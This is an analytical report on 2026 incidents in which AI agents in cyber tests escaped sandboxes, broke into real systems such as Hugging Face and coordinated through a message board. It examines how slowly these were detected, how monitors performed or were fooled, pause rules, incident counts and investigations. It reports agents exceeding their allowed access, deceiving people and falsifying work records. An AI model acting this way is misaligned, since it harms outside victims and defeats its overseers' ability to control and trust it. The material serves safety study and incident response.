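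This view has a lot in its favour. The word "rogue" can suggest an agent with plans of its own, but most of these agents were trying to finish a task someone had set. It can also draw attention away from the organisation that chose the task, removed the filters and left the connection open. If a company's safety depends on its staff checking a setting, and nobody does, the company is responsible for what follows.

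But human error doesn't explain why models behaved so differently once they were online. Irregular argues that its incident isn't evidence of anything notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable point about ability, but it does little to explain the models' conduct, since Google's models stopped after identifying real companies and Opus 4.7 did not. Human error also explains OpenAI's case less well, because its agents broke through a barrier that people had built and tested.

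Anthropic has revised its view that the incidents were mainly operational. It accepts that isolation would have prevented them but argues that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". This is the better position, because people will keep making configuration errors. After the incidents, Anthropic searched its internal evaluations and found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to an external breach. Irregular itself expects that better use of existing safeguards may not be enough as models become stronger.

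Blaming the model does not excuse the developer either, since people chose how to train it. Missing barriers can be fixed faster than a model's behaviour. A tester can close a connection and verify the fix the same day, while Mythos 5's biased reasoning has no single known cause that Anthropic could remove. Developers should therefore restore the barriers before they resume high-risk tests, and treat better model behaviour as protection against gaps that nobody has noticed.

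## Detecting an incident and stopping it

Once an agent gets past a barrier, the harm depends largely on how soon someone notices and ends the run. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents but have not improved as quickly at detecting a loss of control. The record from July supports this, since OpenAI recognised the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, and Anthropic learned of its cases from stored transcripts.

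### How long detection took

OpenAI had warnings for almost two months. On 26 May, agents used the internal package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue, and the agents kept control of the service until it crashed on 4 July.

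While recovering from the crash, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The alert that ended the tests came about eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and by then the intrusion into Hugging Face had been over for six days.

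Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model it used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested both companies were investigating the same attack.

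AISI was much faster. Its agents began acting without authorisation on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and it found the malicious code the agent had proposed to a public project. AISI had stopped everything within an hour of the alert, but before the alert, agents had been acting against real people unnoticed for up to three days.

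Anthropic's delays were the longest. Its review in late July used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, about seven months after the January incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but the searchers already knew about those four, so finding them again is only a weak test of whether the method would find an incident they didn't know about.

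| Organisation | When agents acted | How the organisation found out | How quickly it stopped the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Online from 8 July; inside Hugging Face 11–13 July | Security alert on 19 July | Began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Security alert on 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic | January; April–July | Transcript reviews in July and August | The runs had already ended |

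### Missing monitors, misread signals and lost messages

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better monitor would help with only some of these failures. Detection can fail because no monitor is running, because staff misunderstand a signal, or because they do not pass it to someone who can stop the run, and all three happened at OpenAI.

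Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident took place, so the agents with the fewest filters also had no monitor reading their reasoning. AISI similarly had nothing designed to watch its evaluation as it ran, and caught its agents through general security monitoring. General monitoring can still be useful. In another AISI test, which a faulty set-up had made impossible to complete, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service while trying to reach the evaluation systems. AISI found no damage.

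The monitoring worked on 27 June, in that OpenAI's responders knew agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network, but staff did not think this justified stopping the test. On 5 July they found an administrator-level break-in and responded much as a security team would to any other, by closing the known weakness, replacing the service and telling the software's maker. These steps were reasonable, but OpenAI now says it had not understood what the episode meant for containment or for the model's alignment.

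Teams also failed to pass on information. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen an agent using it in May and responders had identified it only eight days earlier. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but the company's summary, published the same day, says they "should have", which seems fairer.

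Extending monitors to every high-risk evaluation would close the first gap. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Addressing the other failures requires rules about what staff must report, to whom, and what happens next. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The team saw signs of both in May.

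### Replaying the incidents with newer monitors

Developers have since run newer monitors on records of the incidents. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach. Agents first read files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have come before 04:38 UTC on 10 July. It is less clear whether the monitor would also have protected the Modal customer, because agents took control of that customer's application on the morning of 9 July.

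OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report the exact rate or how often the system would have interrupted harmless work.

Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block attempts to escape a sandbox, reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. It also tested two broader systems. Auto mode, a feature of its coding product, checks each action before it happens and can block it. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, using Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter.

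| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions that the offline monitor flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged; no rate given |
| Actions that the offline monitor flagged without seeing the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

Auto mode asks the user what to do after three denials in a row. If each action has an independent probability p of being denied, the average wait for three consecutive denials is:

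(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. Real denials probably come in clusters, which would shorten the wait, but the difference is still very large. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the monitor had instructions not to block. Somebody would also have to be available to answer the question during an unattended test.

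The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's biased reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed. Hiding the reasoning raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%. But reasoning can also help a monitor catch incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A developer could run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that sees only actions and their results, then investigate when either raises an alarm. This would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms.

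Any monitor also depends on the records it reads. Some agents falsified records of their work, although OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read. Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

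### Why hindsight makes monitors look better

Detecting the incident is easier in these replays than it would have been in July, because the monitor's designers now know what happened and can tell it what to look for. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring techniques "using the hindsight of our investigation", specifically to find more of the behaviour seen in the incident. This is sensible preparation for a similar attack, but it makes the claimed day of warning weak evidence of how early the monitor would detect a different one.

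Anthropic's results may show how much hindsight matters. The monitors it had recently built to catch sandbox escapes did well on all the incidents, but auto mode, which it had not built for this failure, would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions. The two systems also differ in other ways, so hindsight may explain only part of the gap.

Replaying known incidents also doesn't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. The 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review included six from the three incidents it disclosed in July. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would have raised about 141 false alarms, and only about one alert in 25 would have been real. If it had wrongly flagged 1%, about one alert in 236 would have been real. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts.

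This problem is especially bad in cyber tests, where the agent is supposed to attack something. The classifiers that would have blocked Anthropic's incidents would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved agent at the same point. Anthropic does not use these classifiers or auto mode in cyber evaluations because they flag so much. A useful monitor for these tests has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anyone else, so it needs a list of what is in scope.

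A recorded run also cannot show how an agent would react to being blocked. Anthropic partly addressed this by resuming some runs from the point where auto mode would have denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these experiments and does not know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

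A fairer test would fix the monitor's design in advance and mix unfamiliar incidents with many ordinary runs. People who did not know which were which would then handle the alerts. AISI came closer to this with a monitor for cheating in its evaluations. It estimated how many cases the monitor missed by comparing its output with examples found by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. None of the developers' replays tests whether staff would have acted on the alert, which was the failure on 27 June.

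### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main change to its incident response is the rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Previously, a test continued unless staff found a reason to stop it. The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system pages staff, which is meant to happen within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.

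If staff had applied the rule to the 19 July alert, they would have paused the tests by 12:33 UTC. They began stopping them at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and gained control of the machine their environment ran on. However, OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only after investigating. Staff who do not know which test caused an alert have to pause every test that might have, so the tools OpenAI is building to halt whole groups of tests are an important part of the rule.

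It is less clear whether the new rule would have led to a pause on 27 June. A strict reading would have required one, because the alert was genuine and the responders knew which test had caused it. But they might have called it a false alarm because they thought the activity was harmless. OpenAI should define a false alarm as an alert reporting behaviour that did not happen. Otherwise staff could still make the same misjudgement.

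Even when everyone follows the rule, the pause can come an hour after the activity is discovered. On 11 July, working credentials were on the message board for others to use 26 minutes after agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face server. A 30-minute deadline is therefore fast enough only if the alert comes at an earlier stage, such as when an agent first gets online. OpenAI aims eventually to have the most severe alerts shut down a run automatically.

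### Emergency plans written before the incidents

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND a year before these events, found a similar weakness in the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The report recommended that developers write escalation procedures, practise them in regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommended that governments agree on detection criteria, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who disclose problems.

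The 27 June decision is good evidence for their point about thresholds. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to pause automatically when agents moved through its network, on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the movement was. An exercise might also have revealed that the people running the response did not know what other teams had seen. Neither measure has been tested in a comparable incident, so this argument rests on one case.

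RAND's analysis of where detection happens fits the July cases less well. Somani and colleagues say detection currently relies on evaluations before release and monitoring by developers, and they worry that models may behave differently in real use. In July, the danger came from the evaluations themselves, so emergency plans need to cover tests of unreleased models as well as public products.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers the response in more detail and distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental ones. Accidental incidents come from the way systems interact, for example when agents begin to coordinate faster than people can oversee them.

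For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically cut a connection or halt a system when activity passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. Circuit breakers are meant to allow a quick restart, and if one fails, it should leave the system disconnected. For adversaries, he recommends escalation. Officials authorise increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or even power supplies, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

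He wrote this plan for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly, and the July incidents were much less severe than that. But its mildest measures, which affect no more than one data centre, are similar to what OpenAI and AISI did.

The OpenAI case has features of both categories. It looks accidental because the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. But the agents kept finding ways around new restrictions, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher expects an accidental incident to end once people break the connection between the systems involved. OpenAI did this on 5 July by taking the package service offline, but the agents were communicating again about a day after tests resumed.

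He accepts that the categories can overlap. A more serious problem is that responders rarely know an agent's motives in the first hour, and Anthropic took more than a month to revise its own diagnosis. The July timeline suggests using both approaches in sequence. An automatic breaker should stop the run before anyone decides what kind of incident it is, and people should then be as slow to restart it as they would be if the agent were an adversary.

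A circuit breaker that stopped any test meant to be offline when it contacted an unapproved website could have halted OpenAI's agents just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they read any Hugging Face files. The breaker would have had to monitor the package service's outgoing requests. False stops would matter less than in a financial market, because pausing a test does not cut off any customers.

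### Deciding when to restart

OpenAI's most damaging decision may have been to resume testing on 7 July. A 30-minute rule for pausing would not have prevented that decision, because staff had already stopped the activity and believed they had fixed the problem.

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. OpenAI's repairs to the package service had not addressed the model's tendency to look for flaws or to leave messages for other agents. The agents that rebuilt the message board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the earlier route to the internet were available. Part of the threat was therefore in the model itself, and repairing the package service could not remove it.

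The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July were also a new warning, which someone deciding whether to restart could have treated as a reason to wait. OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time.

After 19 July, OpenAI was far more cautious. It shut down the research model's family by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. To be sure it has stopped a model, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every place the model is running. OpenAI now decides on restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It also plans to specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it.

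Operators should also reconsider during a run whether to continue it. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi argues that whenever an agent gains a new capability, its operator should reconsider which tools it can use and whether the task should go on. In OpenAI's case, the agents' first internet access in May and their administrator access in June would each have prompted such a review. Reviewing every small change across thousands of agents would be impractical, but an operator could limit reviews to a few events, such as an agent obtaining new credentials.

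### Telling the people affected

Victims who know about an intrusion can limit the damage by replacing stolen credentials, restoring records and checking what else an agent touched. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it connected the two investigations, but nine days after agents first entered. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account, and the two worked together to inform the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, although notice of the January incident came at least seven months late.

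In these cases, most of the delay came before the operator knew that anyone needed to be notified. OpenAI's new plan assigns someone to coordinate notifications "where appropriate" but sets no deadline for contacting victims, which is a separate matter from statutory reporting deadlines. A deadline of about a day after discovery would be reasonable, since a first warning only needs to identify the affected system and the credentials to replace.

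Outsiders can also catch what developers and testers miss, as Hugging Face, PyPI and the open-source maintainer did in these cases. When Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, any developer running large cyber tests could have searched its own logs for "Hugging Face". OpenAI took four days to make the connection, and only after a separate alert. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service. A standing contact point at each developer, where victims could send such details, might have shortened the search.

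## Counting, grading and investigating incidents

Counts include only detected incidents, so slow or failed detection also makes it harder to estimate how common rogue incidents are. Public totals range from 22 to more than 1,600, mostly because organisations count different things and look in different places.

### How the counts are made

A single event can produce very different numbers depending on whether one counts incidents, runs or agents. AISI's case is one incident with unauthorised actions in 10 separate runs. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is one incident involving about 700 agents, and Anthropic's seven runs make up four incidents. Most catalogues count incidents, but runs are probably the best unit for estimating how likely an agent is to leave its scope, because each run is a separate opportunity to do so.

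As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of AI agents it conducted in February and March, so the list predates the summer's disclosures. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests but listed only those it thought most interesting.

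Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Nearly half the catalogue therefore involves Claude models, but that may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for incidents in ordinary use of AI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how it searches the social network X for posts that mention AI and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap AI model reduced these to 183,420 that might describe an AI system acting deceptively or against its user's wishes.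 Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post out of 9, and 895 scored at least 5, the threshold for clear evidence. Merging posts about the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

Most of these cases are fairly weak. About 74% scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or minor misconduct, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

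The scoring is also hard to check. On a test set of 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. But if the model wrongly scored just 0.25% of the 183,420 posts at 5 or more, there would be about 459 false reports, more than half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. The model may also have missed real incidents, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues told it to choose the lower score when in doubt.

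Bouke is stricter and requires each incident to have a primary source, such as a report from the developer, the evaluator or a government body. A search covering January 2025 to 26 September 2026 found 22 incidents that qualified. Only one, the deletion of a live database in July 2025, happened in ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training. The list therefore barely overlaps with the Observatory's, so neither total can be used to check the other.

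| Source | Period | Where the cases come from | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | List as of June 2026 | METR's own tests, public documents, companies | 44 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | October 2025 to March 2026 | Posts on X with an image or a shared chat | 698 |
| Bouke's audit | January 2025 to September 2026 | Primary sources only | 22 |

### Whether incidents are becoming more common

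The Observatory recorded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with the number of posts that passed the first filter, which grew 1.7-fold. The number of incidents per post that passed therefore rose roughly 2.9-fold, an increase that more posting cannot explain.

That is reasonable evidence of a change in what people were reporting, but it doesn't show that each agent had become more likely to misbehave. The comparison adjusts for how much people posted but not for how much they used agents. If the number of agent sessions also grew about fivefold over those months, the rate per session did not change. Agents also leave records of what they did, such as deleted files, which make better evidence than a strange remark from a chatbot. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore by itself raise the number of high-scoring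 posts.

Later figures are less certain. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a summary on the anonymous website 0dev, gives 306 for July, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. The two differ on the running total. Eastern Eye gives more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, whereas 0dev gives 1,664 by August without limiting the figure to that year.

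If the July figure is right, it is slightly lower than the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. Unless the Observatory changed its method, incidents returned to about that level in July after a quieter June. Publicity may also have contributed to the rise. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and people who had read about the attack were probably more likely to notice and post about similar behaviour.

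Databases that rely on news coverage have a related problem. The OECD's automated incident monitor filed a news story about the Observatory's July count as an incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). General databases also miss much of what the Observatory finds. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July, covering AI failures of every kind. The Observatory recorded about twice as many in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists prefer novel or emotive stories with measurable harm, so a coding agent that lies about a deleted file rarely makes the news.

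### Grading severity

Grading incidents by severity can stop a count from treating a deleted file and an attack on a company as equals. METR grades each incident on two four-tier scales, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and one for deception. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the task's bounds, and in the highest it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The scales are practical for safeguard designers because each tier corresponds to a level of protection.

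Twenty-five of METR's 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, an incident in which an agent did erase the evidence would be unlikely to reach the catalogue, which makes this conclusion less reassuring. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each tier, and seven of them came from that model's own system card.

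The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrows its method from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of a threat. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* names seven such signs, including deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition, and sets out warning levels from 0 to 5:

| Level | What IST expects to see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
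| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, and harm occurs at scale |

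IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026, rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2. IST reasoned that the agents' behaviour had moved from test environments into production systems and that all the cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

The rating is debatable even under IST's own criteria. IST found three signs in the AISI case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three signs in a single case is one criterion for Level 4. The case therefore belongs at Level 4 if one criterion is enough, but Level 2 is defensible if a case must meet them all, because these incidents were not widespread. Level 3 is also plausible, since agents from two companies had broken into real systems. IST made its assessment before Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted a company's records and before Google confirmed its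 own case. A government would have to specify how the criteria combine before tying emergency powers to such a scale.

All these cases fall into deviation, the lowest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. That is compatible with a Level 2 warning on IST's scale, because their scale measures how bad an outcome was and how hard it was to interrupt, while IST's measures how far the warning signs have spread. A harmless event can be an important warning, so a single number combining the two scales would be less useful than either one alone.

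### Why there is no rate for ordinary use

A rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. The Observatory has none, because nobody knows how many sessions the people posting on X ran without trouble. AISI and Anthropic do have denominators, but their figures are wildly different:

| Figure | Runs with an incident | Runs or transcripts examined | Apparent rate |
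|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times that of Anthropic's first review. The two organisations tested different mixes of models and counted different things. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any unauthorised action against a real person or organisation. Anthropic counted break-ins, which its agents could commit only if somebody had left a connection open. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had a working connection, the rate among those runs would be 0.6%, about 140 times the rate across all its runs.

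The choice of denominator can easily make an incident rate misleading. Anthropic's wider search included training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security, which lowered the apparent rate by a factor of about 2,900 even though the agents' behaviour was the same.

AISI's 8% is an average over the models and runs it tested, not a general rate for AI agents. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no incidents in 44 runs, so a different mix of models would have given a different average. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found notes that earlier agents had left.

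Neither organisation's figure can be used as the incident rate in ordinary use, because both come from exercises in which the agent had orders to attack something and the usual filters were off. Incidents should be rarer in most office and coding work, which is less provocative. But people at work often give agents access to live files and accounts, and may never review what the agents did. The number of incidents also depends on the number of runs. At one incident in 23,501 runs, a service handling a million runs a day would have about 43 incidents a day.

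Bouke's audit of 102 controlled evaluations shows how difficult it is to combine their results into rates. The evaluations measure an agent's effort in 17 different units, including tool calls and minutes of clock time, and 79 do not distinguish running out of budget from failure. Eighty-seven record whether an agent left its scope or violated its specification, but only 20 of those also treat safe stopping as an outcome in its own right.

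### Incidents that never reach the record

Simple totals of incidents make more open companies look worse, because most of the summer's disclosures were voluntary and companies differ in what they think is worth disclosing. Google, for example, had decided that its case did not call for a public statement. Anthropic published three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

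Bouke notes that the incidents cluster between April and July 2026 and the disclosures between July and September. More capable models could really have misbehaved more often in those months, but the same pattern would appear if one disclosure led several companies to search their recent records. Anthropic's search eventually found a case from January, and older ones may remain in logs that nobody has read. Detection and disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, OpenAI detected this 54 days later, and the public learned of it 44 days after that.

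In the January incident, Anthropic's first search failed because it never reached the relevant transcripts, so reading the ones it did find more carefully would not have helped. The wider search covered far more transcripts, but its first stage looked for signs of internet access and set aside about 98% of them. It was not designed to find an agent that broke into another part of Anthropic's own network without going online. Anthropic says the search found no other case of similar or worse severity, but does not say how many less severe cases there were.

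A developer could estimate how much its search misses by planting known examples. Someone outside the search team would add, say, 50 realistic incident transcripts to the records. If the search found 45, the developer could estimate that it misses about 10% of similar incidents. The estimate would not cover kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant, but it would be much more informative than repeating the search and finding the same incidents.

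### What investigators can examine

Counts give little information about causes, so METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its proposal. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the root cause, checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

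METR wants outside researchers to have enough access to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model changes. METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner.

METR's agreement with OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark had contributed. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to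 a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI had requested the question about the benchmark. The question was fair, given how many agents had impossible tasks, but it meant that METR could examine the test as a cause but not the training. In early August, IST noted that the review would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation, as METR had already made clear. Advocacy groups had meanwhile asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation.

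The narrow scope helped METR publish a detailed outside account four weeks after reaching the agreement. But whether OpenAI's fixes will work depends largely on matters METR could not ask about, and the public still has to rely on OpenAI for that information.

Within its scope, METR had good but incomplete evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and METR estimates that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. METR also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Because OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, METR could not test how that model would behave under other conditions.

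The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about. When an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

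METR found no specific case of its analysis agents lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. It also says the work could not have been done in the time available without the agents. A second model from another developer, or people reading a random sample of passages in full, could have provided a partial check.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but METR could tell readers if something important was missing. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason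 to worry about future invitations.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. By early December, METR had not published findings. Anthropic has released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of that case.

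Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic went further in October by letting METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do. But two other METR reviews of Anthropic show that access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a company risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

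METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions affected the basis for its conclusions. Agreements for incident investigations should include at least that right, and could also let a second outside group read the unredacted version and say whether it supports the conclusions.

### What an incident report should record

Most incidents will never get an outside investigation, so much depends on what the developer or tester writes down. Bouke proposes a short list of facts that every incident report should contain, drawn from what was missing in the 22 cases:

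| What to record | State of the 22 cases |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent could have completed the task within scope | Unknown in nine |
| Whether the agent had a way to stop, and whether it used it | Only one report says whether a way to stop existed |
| What let the action take effect, such as open internet access or an exposed credential | Open internet access in 19 |
| How many agents took part and how they shared information | Number unknown in one |
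| Dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure | Detection date missing for most incidents in evaluations |

Outsiders can't reliably fill these gaps. When a second reader classified the same 22 incidents without seeing the first reader's answers, the two agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible, and in 86% on whether several agents had coordinated.

The list should also include how many comparable runs the organisation searched and how it searched them, since no one can calculate a rate otherwise. It should include blocked attempts too, because without them readers can't tell whether the agent tried once or a hundred times, and those cases call for different safeguards. IST asks for the wording of the agents' instructions, which would help readers distinguish a model's misconduct from a badly specified task. After examining three reports and finding AISI's the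 most thorough, IST also asks for a standard disclosure form.

Incident reports should describe what happened separately from why. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents held up for about six weeks, but most of its account of the events has not changed. A form with a section for each would let a developer publish the facts quickly and revise the explanation later.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

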